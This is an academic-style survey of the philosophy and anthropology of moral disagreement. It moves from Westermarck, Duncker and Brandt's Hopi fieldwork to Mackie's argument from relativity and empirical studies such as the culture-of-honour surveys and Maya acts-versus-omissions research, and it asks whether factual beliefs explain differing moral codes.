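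He attributed the killing of aged parents to circumstances. It was especially common among nomadic hunters, whose old people could not keep up on the march. When there was too little food for everyone, the hunters thought it more reasonable for the old to die than the young. Some richer peoples kept the custom after the need had passed, partly from habit and partly to end lingering misery, and the old people often approved of it or insisted on it.

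Westermarck thought that infanticide also came mainly from hardship, since it was especially common among poor tribes and on islands with limited resources. He contrasted Greece, where Aristotle wanted the state to limit the number of children in each marriage, with Rome, which was always at war, needed citizens and rewarded the fathers of large families. Both peoples killed deformed infants, but Roman custom did not encourage infanticide beyond that. This contrast is better evidence than Hume's invented speech by an Athenian father, because historians can establish that Rome needed soldiers without first asking what Romans thought of infanticide. But Rome's customs matched its needs only loosely. Westermarck adds that under the Empire Romans abandoned healthy infants on a large scale and that writers of the time showed little concern about it.

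He explained human sacrifice by people's belief that a god or spirit wanted a human life and that offering one person would save the rest. His evidence was that they mostly made such offerings in war, epidemics, famine and drought, or when the sea or a river threatened them. He called the practice a method of life insurance, absurd but hardly crueller than compelling thousands of men to die in battle for their country. People who object to killing an innocent person whatever the benefit would still reject the practice even if they shared the belief.

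Suicide was a clearer case. Roman law never made it a crime for an ordinary citizen, and a suicide's will remained valid. From the time of Augustine, the Church treated it as the worst form of murder. Westermarck thought the crucial reason was the belief that a suicide dies in the act of sinning, with no time to repent, and so is damned for ever. The French sociologist Émile Durkheim had dismissed the milder opinion of his own day as a passing accident, and Westermarck objected that Durkheim had ignored the source of the earlier severity. If Westermarck was right, historians should find that opinion became milder where people gave up the doctrine and stayed severe where they kept it.

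Laws against homosexuality fit less neatly. Westermarck thought that disapproval of homosexual acts began in disgust, but that disgust alone had never been strong enough to produce very drastic laws. He traced the death penalty to the Hebrews' hatred of the Canaanite religion, which had male temple prostitutes. Christianity took over the Hebrew view, and medieval laws repeatedly named sodomy alongside heresy and punished both alike. Westermarck classed this case under religious belief, but hatred of a foreign religion is at least partly a feeling. Someone might correct a lawmaker's belief that God will drive his people from a polluted land, but the lawmaker might still hate the foreigners and whatever he associates with them.

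### The reach of feeling

Westermarck found that small tribal societies and large modern ones had much the same rules against killing and theft, but that the rules protected different people. Most tribes allowed their members to kill or rob a stranger who was not a guest, and often praised them for it. On the Baltic coast, congregations prayed for God to bless the shore with many shipwrecks. In Athens, the penalty for intentionally killing a citizen was death and loss of property, but the penalty for killing a non-citizen was only exile.

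He thought that rules came to protect more people mainly because the "altruistic sentiment", his name for kindly feeling towards others, had widened, encouraged by peaceful contact between peoples. He also used differences in the strength and range of this feeling, which Sidgwick called concern, to explain why people disagree about how much they must sacrifice for others and how well they should treat animals.

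Some philosophers replied that reason requires people to extend their rules to everyone. Westermarck answered that it requires much less. A man who thinks it wrong to cheat his countrymen but permissible to cheat foreigners can be impartial, as long as he applies the same rule to a foreigner who cheats him. Westermarck saw nothing unreasonable in putting his own family or country first, provided he allowed other people to do the same. If so, a people with narrow sympathies need not be contradicting themselves, and neither appeals to consistency nor new information will widen their concern.

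Westermarck once discussed Sidgwick's moral axioms with him. Sidgwick said that people who knew enough facts would agree if their moral consciousness were "sufficiently developed". Westermarck suspected that in practice "sufficiently developed" meant agreeing with the speaker. His objection is a good one unless there is some way to tell whose moral consciousness is well developed without looking at their moral judgments.

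Westermarck's own examples also mix feeling with belief. Some people argued that God sent shipwrecks as a punishment, so it was impious to show mercy to the victims. Westermarck attributed the nineteenth century's growing sympathy for animals partly to declining faith in the doctrine that God made animals for man, partly to the theory of evolution, and partly to a more vivid idea of what animals suffer. These are all changes in what people believed or noticed, and the feeling may have followed from them. But the belief may also have followed from the feeling, since people who lived off wrecks had a motive to accept the argument about divine punishment.

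Westermarck was sure that feelings often differ when beliefs do not. He pointed out that the same danger frightens one man and not another, and that thoughtful, well-educated people have moral disagreements that nobody can resolve. But he did not show that any two peoples held the same beliefs about a practice and judged it differently. In *Ethical Relativism*, Brandt described Westermarck's earlier and larger book, *The Origin and Development of the Moral Ideas* (1906), as one of the most influential statements of relativism, with encyclopedic documentation but somewhat unsophisticated methods. Yet Westermarck agreed with much of Sidgwick's explanation. He wrote that moral differences depend "in a very large measure" on ideas about the nature and consequences of conduct, and he rested his case against objective morality on the differences that those ideas do not explain.

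### Duncker and Asch on what an act means

In 1939 the Gestalt psychologist Karl Duncker argued in the journal *Mind* that relativists had not shown that moral codes disagree in ways that facts do not explain. As Ragsdale explains in *Beyond Relativism and Absolutism* (2003), relativists pointed to practices that one people condemned and another accepted, and Duncker asked whether both peoples were judging the same thing. Two people may see the same behaviour and take it for different acts. Duncker called what each of them takes it to be its situational meaning. People who give opposite verdicts on an act that means the same to both have different values, but they may have the same values if their verdicts differ only where the meanings differ.

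Duncker took the example of lending at interest. He argued, much as Stewart had, that people condemned it in biblical times because borrowers usually borrowed out of need. Under capitalism people borrow to produce something and sell it at a profit, and it seems fitting that the lender should have a share. Duncker concluded that people still judged usury as they had before, but that lending had acquired a new meaning and was therefore judged differently. His two periods correspond to the invented societies A and B.

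Solomon Asch developed the argument in his *Social Psychology* (1952). He held that the meaning and value of an act depend on how it relates to its surroundings, and called this relational determination. A relativist, he wrote, has to show that people can attach "different and opposed evaluations" to "the identical situation". Asch also thought that relativists made the same mistake as absolutists, who believe that certain acts are right or wrong whatever the context. An absolutist who condemns interest everywhere ignores who is borrowing and why, and so does a relativist who infers that two peoples' values conflict because one condemns interest and the other allows it.

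How much this proves depends on what "meaning" includes. Duncker wrote that interest "no longer means an exploitation of necessities or passions", and "exploitation" is partly a moral term. The people of the invented society D, who give distressed borrowers very little weight, would hardly call their loans exploitation. If this counts as a difference in meaning, A and D fit Duncker's claim that verdicts differ only where meanings differ. But A and D could agree on every fact about D's loans and still disagree about whether to allow them. If "meaning" is defined this broadly, the claim would also be true of fundamental disagreements, so it would be no argument against relativism.

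One of Ragsdale's own examples has the same difficulty. He says that the dispute about abortion often depends on whether people believe a foetus is fully human. But two people could agree about everything an embryologist could tell them and still disagree about whether the foetus is fully human, because "fully human" partly expresses how much protection they think it deserves.

In a 1985 study, Ragsdale used a questionnaire to have people rank values such as equality in order of importance, and asked what they understood by each. People who ranked equality high tended to understand it quite differently from people who ranked it low. Duncker would have predicted this, but it does not show whether the ranking or the understanding came first. A woman may rank equality low because she thinks it means equal pay for unequal work, or she may describe it that way because she already dislikes it.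 One could find out by describing a particular policy in detail to both groups and seeing whether they still disagreed about it.

A fieldworker therefore needs a narrower definition of an act's meaning, one that includes only what one side could say about the act in words the other side could accept without changing its verdict. "Many of these borrowers will lose their land" would count, but "lending is exploitation" would not. Under this definition, a single well-documented exception would be enough to refute Duncker's claim.

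### Brandt and the Hopi birds

In the 1940s, Richard Brandt looked among the Hopi of Arizona for moral disagreement that factual beliefs did not explain. Collier explains that Brandt thought anthropologists had recorded plenty of moral diversity, but that their methods could not show whether any of it was "ultimate", his word for fundamental. Anthropologists had described conflicting attitudes without establishing whether different factual beliefs explained them. Brandt asked people whether various kinds of conduct were right or wrong, and why they thought so. Some of his Hopi informants remarked on how hard his questions were, and the suggestion that an ethical question might have no right answer amazed them.

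Hopi children often kept birds as pets and killed them by playing roughly with them. Brandt thought that the Hopi were more permissive about cruelty to animals than his own society was, and he looked for a factual belief that would explain this. He found no disagreement about how much pain animals feel, which would have been the obvious explanation, and no other factual disagreement that explained the different moral judgments. He called this a "basic difference of attitude" in *Hopi Ethics* (1954) and an "ultimate difference of ethical principle" in *Ethical Theory* (1959).

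In terms of the formula from the first section, Brandt argued that both peoples believed the same probabilities *p*, so their weights *w* must have differed. Suppose a child gains 3 units of pleasure from the game and the bird loses 10. People who give the bird full weight get 3 − 10 = −7 and forbid the game, while people who give it a weight of 0.2 get 3 − 2 = +1 and allow it.

However, different beliefs could produce the same pair of verdicts. If Hopi parents had thought handling birds taught children something valuable, they might have put the child's gain at 12 units, and the total would have been +2 even with full weight for the bird. They might also have agreed that birds feel pain but thought it slight, perhaps a loss of 2 units instead of 10, which would give +1. Westermarck mentions another possible belief, attributing to North American Indians the conviction that nobody can kill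 an animal without its permission. That is a sweeping generalisation about many peoples, but anyone who held the belief could think that an animal had suffered without being wronged. There is no evidence that any of these beliefs explains the Hopi case, but they show why it was not enough to establish that the Hopi thought animals could suffer.

The philosopher John Ladd made a comparable study of the Navaho, *The Structure of a Moral Code* (1957), which Brandt praised for its attention to problems of method. Brandt also used the Navaho to illustrate how hard it is to show that two people's moral views conflict. Suppose an American thinks an act is wrong and wants to know whether a Navaho disagrees. The Navaho language may have no expression that means "morally wrong". The Navaho may feel no guilt about the act, but it is unclear whether that shows he thinks it permissible. He may merely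 have different preferences, and it is unclear whether that counts as moral disagreement. A fieldworker can try to avoid these difficulties by asking abstract questions, but Brandt warned that people may misunderstand them and give unreliable answers.

### The scolding and the factory farms

These difficulties also apply to the example of the birds. Brandt recorded that Hopi adults often scolded children for playing roughly with the birds, and Collier takes this as a reason to doubt that the Hopi permitted cruelty to animals. Michele Moody-Adams argued in *Fieldwork in Familiar Places* (1997) that, to the extent that the Hopi did tolerate cruelty, so did other Americans, who widely accept factory farms and other brutal practices. Collier concludes that Brandt faces a dilemma, because either the Hopi did not permit cruelty or they permitted it much as their neighbours did.

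The scolding counts against Brandt only if the adults scolded for the bird's sake. Parents also scold children for being noisy or for breaking things, and a mother might not want to lose another pet. Brandt could have settled this with his own method by asking the adults why they scolded as well as what they thought of the game.

Even if Hopi parents minded about the bird, they may not have minded much. Westermarck stressed that moral disapproval comes in degrees. One parent may regard rough play as ordinary naughtiness and another as a serious wrong. With the numbers used above, a Hopi parent who gave the bird a weight of 0.4 would reach 3 − 4 = −1, while a parent who gave it full weight would reach 3 − 10 = −7. Both would forbid the game, and Brandt could still have been right that their attitudes differed.

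Duncker would have recognised a weakness in the comparison with factory farms, because the acts being compared are different. Someone who buys cheap eggs does not watch the hens, may not know how they live, and is feeding a family. A more informative comparison would be with what other Americans think of a child who handles a bird so roughly that it dies. They might condemn the child and still buy the eggs. Westermarck had noticed a similar inconsistency among people who called vivisectors cowards for hurting animals for science but admired sportsmen who hurt them for amusement.

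Moody-Adams's objection does succeed against the broader conclusion that the Hopi gave animals in general less weight than other Americans did. People who are tender towards pets but indifferent to hens may have different ideas about which animals deserve kindness, without being kinder overall. Brandt later gave cruelty as an example of something that people everywhere disapprove of, so he presumably did not think that the Hopi approved of cruelty as such. That leaves his narrower claim that the Hopi and other Americans judged one kind of act differently, or with different severity, for reasons unrelated to factual beliefs, though the scolding makes even this uncertain.

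To settle the matter, someone would have had to describe the same incident to a group of Hopi adults and a group of other Americans, and ask both how serious it was. The researcher could then have asked those who would scold the child whether they would still do so if the bird felt nothing, and those who would let the game go on whether they would stop it if the bird suffered as much as a child with a broken arm. Anyone who said yes to the second question would have shown that their tolerance depended on a belief about how much birds suffer. Brandt would have had a much stronger case if the groups had agreed about the bird's suffering and the child's benefit but still disagreed about the game.

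### What a fieldworker has to record

The Hopi case suggests that a record of verdicts and reasons is not enough. To tell a derived disagreement from a fundamental one, a fieldworker needs at least the following, from both of the peoples under comparison:

| What to record | Why it matters | What to ask about the birds |
|---|---|---|
| The act, in words that both sides accept | Otherwise they may be judging different acts | Did the child mean to hurt the bird, and did anyone expect it to die? |
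| The verdict and how serious the wrong is | Silence may hide disapproval, and scolding may have other causes | Is this worse than breaking a pot? |
| Beliefs about harms and benefits, including their size | One side may see a gain, or a smaller harm, that the other does not | How much does the bird suffer, and what does the child learn? |
| Whether the verdict would change if a stated reason were false | People may have found the reason after reaching the verdict | Would you still object if the bird felt nothing? |
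| Any change of verdict after a belief changes | People may be wrong about what would change their minds | What do people say now who used to think that birds felt nothing? |

The last two rows are there because of people like Smith's Greek philosophers, who found their reasons for infanticide after custom had already made them approve of it. Asking them whether they would give up the custom if it did no public good would have been useful, but finding out what people did once they came to believe it did none would have been more useful.

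It is also harder to show that a disagreement is fundamental than that it is derived. If people correct a belief and come to agree as a result, their disagreement was derived. Nobody can observe as directly that a disagreement is fundamental, because there may always be some belief that the fieldworker did not ask about. A search that finds no such belief is stronger evidence the more thorough it was. Suppose that a disagreement has a 50% chance of being fundamental before anyone investigates, and that a set of questions uncovers the responsible belief in 60% of derived cases. If the questions uncover nothing, the probability that the disagreement is fundamental rises to 0.5 / (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.4), or about 71%. With questions that uncover the belief in 90% of derived cases, it rises to about 91%. A fieldworker who reports finding no factual disagreement should therefore also report which beliefs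 he asked about, so that readers can judge what he might have missed.

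## The philosophical dispute over what moral disagreement shows, since 1977

In 1977 the Australian philosopher J. L. Mackie used the variety of moral codes to argue that there are no objective values. He was arguing against moral realism, the view that some moral claims are true whatever anyone thinks or feels about them, and that people can find out which ones. Realists defended their view with Sidgwick's earlier explanation that people often disagree about right and wrong only because they disagree about the facts.

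The dispute involves two easily confused questions. The first is whether differing beliefs explain why moral codes differ, which Brandt tried to test among the Hopi. The second is whether morality is objective. Many philosophers since Mackie have cared about the first because they expected its answer to settle the second, but it settles much less than they hoped.

### Mackie's argument from relativity

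Mackie's argument, in *Ethics: Inventing Right and Wrong*, is short. One way to set it out is:

1. Moral codes vary between societies and periods, and moral beliefs vary between groups and classes within a society.
2. People's ways of life explain this variation better than the theory that everyone perceives the same objective values and most people perceive them badly.
3. If we can explain people's moral beliefs without objective values, we have no good reason to believe in such values.
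4. So we have no good reason to believe in objective values.

Mackie stated the first two steps. Philosophers disagree about how he meant to get from those steps to his conclusion, and the third step is only one way to reach it.

His example for the second step was monogamy. He thought people approve of monogamy because they live monogamously, rather than the reverse. In the passage that MIT OpenCourseWare quotes, he says the causal connection seems to be "mainly that way round", so he allowed for some influence in the other direction. He also admitted that disagreement alone proves nothing, since scientists disagree too. But he thought scientists disagree because they draw speculative inferences from inadequate evidence, whereas people disagree about monogamy because they have grown up with different kinds of marriage.

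The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that this explanation does not settle whether there are moral facts. People might approve of monogamy because they grew up with it, and monogamy might still be right. Similarly, most children believe that seven eights are fifty-six because a teacher told them, and it is true. But teachers say fifty-six because people can count seven rows of eight, so the full explanation of the children's belief includes its truth. A realist needs a similar explanation of why people approve of monogamy, one that includes its being right, and Mackie's point was that nobody seems to have one.

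Some moral realists find evidence for their view in cases where people have come to agree. They cite slavery, which people once debated fiercely and now almost universally condemn, as a sign that people are discovering moral truths. If changes in ways of life explain this agreement as well as they explain the earlier disagreement, realists lose that evidence. This would show only that realism isn't needed to explain what people believe, not that it is false.

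Mackie's followers can use disagreement as direct evidence against realism only if they also assume that people in favourable circumstances would come to agree about any moral truth. Realism then predicts less disagreement among people in those circumstances than there is. A realist could avoid this prediction by saying that moral truths exist but nobody can discover them. Few do, because that position, in the philosopher Russ Shafer-Landau's words, "contains about zero appeal". Most have argued instead that the people who disagree are not in favourable circumstances.

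### The reply from differing beliefs

The American philosopher Richard Boyd made the boldest version of this reply in 1988. He believed that agreement on non-moral issues would "eliminate almost all disagreement" about the moral issues that come up in ordinary life. David Brink made a weaker claim in 1989, that many genuine moral disagreements depend on disagreements about non-moral facts. The death penalty is a common example. If one person supports it because she thinks it deters murderers, and another opposes it because he thinks it doesn't, criminologists could in principle settle their dispute.

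Boyd and Brink made the same kind of claim as Sidgwick, but for a different purpose. Sidgwick wanted to show that moral rules follow effects on happiness. A realist needs to show only that people who disagree are in a poor position to see the truth. Ignorance of the facts could explain this, but realists also point to self-interest, prejudice, lack of imagination and religious authority. Brink stressed that most people have never thought systematically about their moral beliefs. A realist who relies mainly on these other causes can accept that factual beliefs explain rather few moral disagreements.

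Mackie had already considered a related reply, that all societies accept the same general principles and apply them in different circumstances. He thought it only partly successful, because people have other reasons for calling an act wrong besides its breaking a general principle that everyone implicitly accepts. Sidgwick had admitted something similar about how people reach their rules without weakening his correlation, but the point is a bigger problem for Boyd, who needs people to change their verdicts when they learn the facts.

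### Insults in the American South

In the 2000s the philosophers John Doris, Stephen Stich and Alexandra Plakias argued that the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Dov Cohen had found a disagreement that Boyd's reply could not explain. In *Culture of Honor* (1996), Nisbett and Cohen asked why white men in the American South committed certain kinds of violence more often than white men in the North. They attributed the difference to a culture of honour, in which a man must answer an insult with force. Many of the South's early settlers descended from herders in places such as Scotland. Thieves can drive off a herd in a night, so where the law is weak, a herder is safer if everyone knows he retaliates for the smallest offence. Nisbett and Cohen thought the custom, like Sidgwick's survivals, had outlived the conditions that made it useful.

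They surveyed attitudes in the rural South and Midwest by describing various affronts to a man and asking whether he would be justified in responding with violence. Collier reports that southerners were almost twice as likely to answer "extremely justified", and that the researchers controlled for demographic differences other than region. Southerners were also more likely to disapprove of a man who did not respond with violence.

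Nisbett and Cohen then wrote to employers as a fictitious job applicant with a criminal record (described in Fitzpatrick's *Moral Realism, Moral Disagreement, and Moral Psychology*, 2014). In one version, the applicant had accidentally killed a man in a brawl after the man boasted of sleeping with his fiancée. In the other, he had stolen a car when his family badly needed money. Southern employers were more sympathetic to the killer than to the thief, while northern employers treated the two alike. The researchers also staged insults to male students and found that southerners reacted more strongly than northerners. These experiments show that southerners took insults more seriously, but a student's anger is not a moral judgment, and an employer can sympathize with the killer without believing he was right to fight.

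Doris, Stich and Plakias thought that this disagreement between northerners and southerners would probably survive if both sides were informed, rational and impartial. They saw no sign that either group was irrational, and they doubted that southerners had an economic interest in being quick to fight. The two groups presumably agreed about which words were insulting, and had no relevant differences in religion. The philosophers admitted that they had not ruled out every other explanation, but called the work a "potent counterexample" to the realists' prediction of agreement.

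Brian Leiter, and separately Ben Fraser and the psychologist Marc Hauser, doubted that the surveys had found a disagreement about whether violence is permissible. People in the two regions might differ only in how readily they forgive it or how strongly they approve of it. "Extremely justified" is the top answer on a scale, and two people can both think a man may hit someone who insults his wife even if only one of them chooses it.

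### What a man loses by walking away

Collier's objection matters more to whether beliefs explain the difference. He argues that northerners and southerners disagreed about some of the relevant facts. Southerners were more likely to believe that a man who lets an insult pass will lose standing, and that the readiness to fight keeps order, much as Hume's duellists thought that duelling made people polite. When Nisbett and Cohen questioned their participants afterwards, they found that southerners took an insult to concern their own reputation, while northerners thought it reflected only on the person who delivered it.

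An invented example shows how southerners and northerners could have the same values but opposite rules about fighting. Suppose that a fight harms the two men by 6 units in total, and that a man who walks away loses 10 units of standing in the South but only 1 in the North. If everyone counts both men's losses in full, fighting is better than walking away by 10 − 6 = 4 units in the South and worse by 6 − 1 = 5 units in the North. A northerner who learned how much standing a southerner loses by walking away would approve of the southerner's fighting.

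The 10 depends on the moral code that Collier is trying to explain. A southerner who walks away loses standing because other southerners think less of him, and their low opinion is part of that code. Collier's explanation works for one southerner deciding what to do among neighbours whose opinions he cannot change. But for the South as a whole, it explains one moral judgement (that a man may fight) by another (that a man who won't fight deserves contempt).

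To finish the explanation, Collier would have to say why southerners feel this contempt. They may believe that a man who puts up with an insult will also put up with a thief, in which case good evidence that he won't should end their contempt. Or they may find it shameful to back down, and then the disagreement with northerners is probably fundamental. A researcher could try to tell these apart by telling people that nobody else heard the insult or will ever learn of it. A southerner who still thought the man should fight would not be thinking of the man's reputation.

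The belief that honour keeps order avoids this circle, since it is about crime and not about what the neighbours think. It also seems to be false, because Nisbett and Cohen held the culture of honour mainly responsible for the South's relatively high rate of homicide. Collier adds that southerners no longer accept killing as a response to insults and that blood feuds are in disrepute even in remote places. But he does not show that southerners changed their minds because they learned about the homicide rate. Courts might have improved, or southerners might have come to care less about honour.

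Collier also argues that anyone who takes up the moral point of view must set aside beliefs peculiar to his own upbringing, and that fully informed people who do this would agree. Doris and Plakias object that this would leave no disagreement between cultures to discuss. Collier thinks this is irrelevant, because morality, in his view, requires a standpoint that everyone can share. But a southerner's upbringing may have taught him to value honour as well as to hold certain beliefs about it. If he has to set aside the value too, his agreement with northerners is no evidence that beliefs caused their original disagreement.

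So each side has shown less than it claims. Doris and his colleagues assumed that northerners and southerners agreed about the facts, because both would presumably recognise an insult. But the relevant belief may have been about what happens to a man who ignores an insult. Collier found such a belief but did not show that southerners would judge differently without it.

### The magistrate and the mob

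Doris and Plakias's second example, from unpublished research with Kaiping Peng and others, came closer to what a fieldworker would need. The researchers told Chinese and American students about a town with a history of ethnic violence. Someone has committed a murder, and unless the authorities punish somebody at once, the townspeople will riot and kill many others. The authorities don't know who did it, so they frame an innocent man. American students tended to say this was wrong, while Chinese students tended to say it was right and that the townspeople were responsible for the man's punishment.

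The researchers also asked both groups whether the innocent man would suffer and whether the riots would cause suffering, and their answers did not differ significantly. This rules out the most obvious beliefs that might have explained their verdicts, but other beliefs still could. For example, an American might think that officials who frame one man will frame more, or that the truth will come out and cause a worse riot.

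Collier and Fitzpatrick both reply that the two groups of students probably shared basic values. The Chinese students were ready to blame the townspeople, which suggests that they also cared about the man's liberty. The groups may have disagreed only about how to weigh his liberty against the peace of the town. If so, neither group's values would be incomprehensible to the other, but the difference in weights would still be a fundamental disagreement, as it was in Hume's example of the French and the Greeks.

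### Killing and letting die among the Maya

Fraser and Hauser thought a 2010 study of acts and omissions by Linda Abarbanell and Hauser gave better evidence of fundamental disagreement. Most people in earlier studies, largely from cities in technologically advanced countries, thought it worse for a doctor to kill a patient with a lethal dose than to let the patient die by withholding a drug. Abarbanell and Hauser put comparable cases to people in a rural Maya community in the highlands of Chiapas, Mexico. Jarrett (2010) reports in *The remote rural community that thinks letting someone die is as bad* that the villagers did not think harmful acts morally worse than harmful omissions.

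The researchers tried to rule out misunderstanding. They used several stories, including one designed for children, and got the same result. The villagers did draw another common distinction, judging it worse to harm someone as a means to a greater good than as a side effect, so they were not ignoring the details. They also agreed that a person who acts does more to cause the harm than a person who fails to act, but they did not think him more to blame. When Abarbanell and Hauser questioned Maya people from a more urban community, they found the usual pattern.

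This is better evidence than the southern surveys for two reasons. The researchers asked about the belief most likely to explain the verdict, the belief about what caused the harm, and found no relevant difference. The disagreement also concerns a principle that applies to many kinds of conduct, while the surveys concerned how serious one kind of provocation was.

It also fits badly into Sidgwick's scheme. Suppose that a patient will die in either case, and that everyone knows this and cares about him equally. Someone who thinks killing is worse than letting die then has the same foresight and concern for the patient as the villagers. In the earlier formula, he has a threshold *T* that an act of killing must overcome and an omission need not, while the villagers apply much the same standard to both. Sidgwick could reply that the difference comes from circumstances, because in a village where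 people depend on one another's help, they may do more good by treating a failure to help as severely as an injury.

Abarbanell and Hauser suggested an explanation along these lines, that the villagers' close social ties and the obligations that go with them were probably responsible, though they said it needed more research. Close ties may lead villagers to think that anyone who lets another person die is as bad as a killer. Or they may lead villagers to assume that the people in the stories are neighbours or relatives who owe each other help, while a city dweller imagines strangers. In the second case the two groups are judging different acts, as Duncker would have said, and they might agree once they knew who the people were. Researchers could test which explanation is right by saying in the story whether the two people had ever met.

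A realist might also doubt whether the distinction would survive reflection. Brown University (2011) reports that when the psychologist Fiery Cushman scanned people's brains while they judged such cases, those who treated acts and omissions alike had more activity in the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex, a region associated with deliberate, controlled thinking. Cushman had expected instead that people who thought active harm worse had reasoned their way to that view. If people drop the distinction when they think harder, Americans who thought carefully might end up agreeing with the villagers.

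The scan is weak evidence for this, because the extra activity might come from people overriding a strong intuition, which takes effort whether or not the intuition is correct. Cushman's result also does not show that the villagers had deliberated, since they may have held their view as unreflectively as most Americans hold theirs. Someone who gives up the distinction after reflection may not have learned any new fact about killing or letting die. In that case, the disagreement would be fundamental as defined here, though not "radical" in the stronger sense some philosophers use.

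### Disagreement among people who have not reflected

Fitzpatrick generalises this defence of realism. He draws on a theory that Stich himself developed with Chandra Sripada, which holds that children unconsciously absorb the rules of the people around them. As adults they apply those rules quickly and automatically, with strong feelings and little idea of where their verdicts come from. Fitzpatrick points out that many realists expect people to discover moral truths by a much slower method, called reflective equilibrium. Someone who uses it compares her judgements about particular cases with general principles and her other beliefs, and revises whichever she is least sure of until they fit together.

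Hardly any survey respondents have done this. Fitzpatrick concludes that the disagreements between northerners and southerners, or between Chinese and American students, do not show that the method would fail to bring them to agreement. He is right, but the disagreements do not show that it would succeed either. His defence also abandons Boyd's explanation of most of these cases, because if people absorb their moral rules from those around them, factual beliefs may have little influence on their verdicts.

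Leiter answers by pointing to philosophers, who have reflected more than most people. Utilitarians and followers of Kant have read each other's arguments for generations and still disagree about what makes an action right. In 1984, the British philosopher Derek Parfit thought it too early to draw conclusions from such disagreement, because people had studied ethics independently of religion for only a short time. His argument was reasonable then, but it becomes less persuasive with every further generation of disagreement.

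### Smyth against non-moral ignorance

Smyth (2019), in *Moral disagreement and non-moral ignorance*, makes the fullest case against Boyd's explanation. He thinks Mackie's argument is best read as a challenge to our own reliability. Someone today who believes that slavery is wrong has to accept that whole societies, including people who thought sincerely about morality, got this wrong. If moral truths are within everyone's reach, she should be able to explain why she found them and those people did not. Otherwise she seems merely lucky in when and where she was born. Their ignorance of non-moral facts would be a convenient explanation, because she does know more than they did about many subjects.

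Smyth's first objection is that supposedly factual beliefs often contain a moral judgement. Realists sometimes say that racists accepted the equality of all human beings but mistakenly thought that some people were less than human. Smyth quotes Peter the Venerable, a twelfth-century French abbot, who told the Jews that he doubted whether a Jew could be "really human". Peter was arguing with them, so he cannot have thought that they were too unintelligent to follow an argument. Smyth argues that he called them inhuman because they denied that Jesus was the Son of God. They did deny this, so our disagreement with Peter must be about how to treat people who deny it.

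The example does not work quite as well as Smyth thinks. Peter also believed that Jesus was the Son of God and that the Jews were stubbornly refusing to see it, and neither is a moral belief. If he had lost his faith, he would have had no reason to call their denial a sin. But many Christians today share his belief about Jesus and are horrified by what he wrote. That belief cannot explain their disagreement with him, so Smyth's conclusion may well be right about them, unless the disagreement depends on some other belief about why Jews rejected Christianity.

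Smyth's second objection is that people often find their reasons after reaching their verdicts, as Adam Smith thought the Greek philosophers had done with infanticide. Suppose someone says we ought to exterminate cockroaches because they spread disease. If he learned that they don't, he would probably still want to exterminate them, because he finds them disgusting. Smyth thinks beliefs about deterrence play the same part in disputes over the death penalty. Supporters mostly want murderers to get what they deserve, opponents are mostly moved by compassion, and few on either side would change their minds if the evidence on deterrence went against them.

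He admits that an extreme belief could change people's minds, such as the belief that one execution would prevent all future violent crime, but he sets this aside because nobody believes it. The possibility still matters for how we describe the disagreement, because an opponent of the death penalty may object to executions so strongly that he would accept one only if it saved 20 lives. If the serious estimates run from none to 5, no belief the opponent is likely to form will change his verdict, even though he cares about the consequences.

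### How much ignorance could explain

Smyth roughly estimates how many moral disagreements ignorance of non-moral facts could explain. The psychologists Jonathan Haidt and Fredrik Bjorklund claim that intuition, not reasoning, produces the great majority of moral judgements. Smyth assumes that it produces 75% of them, which he considers conservative. For any two moral beliefs, the chance that intuition explains both is then 0.75 × 0.75, or about 56%. The chance that non-moral beliefs explain both is 0.25 × 0.25, or about 6%, so he concludes that ignorance can definitively explain away only about 6% of moral disagreements.

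In the remaining 38% or so, one person relies on a factual belief and the other on intuition. Smyth notes that ignorance can explain some of these disagreements too, and a disagreement ends if either person changes her mind. If correcting the factual beliefs ended half of these mixed cases, the share of disagreements explained by ignorance would rise from about 6% to about 25%.

His calculation also assumes that how one person reaches a view is independent of how the other does, but the subject of a dispute probably affects how both sides think about it. Two people who argue about whether a town should ban wood stoves may both rely on beliefs about smoke, while two people who argue about incest may both rely on disgust. If 25% of disputes were entirely of the first kind and the rest entirely of the second, non-moral beliefs would explain both sides in 25% of disputes, even though 75% of beliefs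 would still be based on intuition.

These figures show that Smyth's 6% depends heavily on his assumption of independence. They are not estimates of how much moral disagreement is derived, because nobody knows whether 75% is right or how often the two sides think alike. Even 25% is far below Boyd's "almost all". Smyth adds that people feel most strongly about their most important moral beliefs, so ignorance is likely to explain even fewer of the disagreements that trouble a realist.

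Suppose people avoid an animal out of a disgust they learned from ancestors who thought it poisonous. As Smyth's objection implies, they would probably still judge it wrong to eat even if they learned it was safe. But their children might grow up without the disgust if nobody had a reason to teach it. Better information could then change a moral code over a few generations without changing the mind of anyone who already accepted it.

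Smyth does not conclude that realism is false, and he suspects that realists can find some other answer. He also thinks that some relativists have the same problem. They say that what is right for a society depends on what its members would believe if they knew the facts, partly to avoid saying that slavery was right wherever people approved of it. But they do not avoid this if slaveholders would have gone on approving of slavery when they knew the facts. Whether the slaveholders' ignorance was also convenient for them is a historical question.

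### Why neither answer settles whether morality is objective

The two questions from the start of this section allow four combinations of answers, and philosophers can hold any of them without contradiction:

| | Morality is objective | Morality is not objective |
|---|---|---|
| Full information would end nearly all moral disagreement | Boyd: informed people would agree because they would find the same moral truths | People would agree because they share a human nature, and nothing else makes their values correct |
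| Much disagreement would survive full information | Sidgwick: people with narrow sympathies fail to see a self-evident principle | Westermarck: people feel differently about the same facts, and no fact makes either side right |

The top right-hand position is easy to overlook, because agreement looks like a sign of truth. If everyone with full information agreed that parents should care for their children, one explanation would be that they had all discovered a moral truth. Another would be that human infants are helpless for years, so people who did not care for them left few descendants. Intelligent creatures that lay thousands of eggs and swim away could know everything we know about children and feel no duty to raise their own. Humans would still agree with each other, but only because they had evolved the same concern for their children.

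Hume's answer to Palamedes was of this kind. Collier describes him as tracing moral disagreements to shared principles of human nature. That is a good reply to someone who thinks custom alone decides what people value, but it doesn't answer Mackie, who could accept that all human beings share some basic values and still deny that anything outside human beings makes those values correct.

Realists can also accept that some disagreement would survive full information. People who know all the same facts may still be selfish, prejudiced or unimaginative, like a landowner who judges a land tax by what he would have to pay. Some realists say that some moral questions have a single correct answer, but that others don't because they involve values that can't be measured against each other. If so, careful people should notice when a question has no single correct answer and stop arguing about it,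 but they argue most about the questions that seem most likely to lack one. Other realists deny that truth requires agreement, since scientists also have long disputes about matters that everyone accepts are factual.

A realist who takes any of these routes still has to say which side of a disagreement is mistaken, and why. Westermarck's objection to Sidgwick applies here. Saying that the northerner has the better developed moral consciousness doesn't help if the only evidence for it is what he thinks about insults.

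## Interviews and experiments on what people believe is harmful, since 1987

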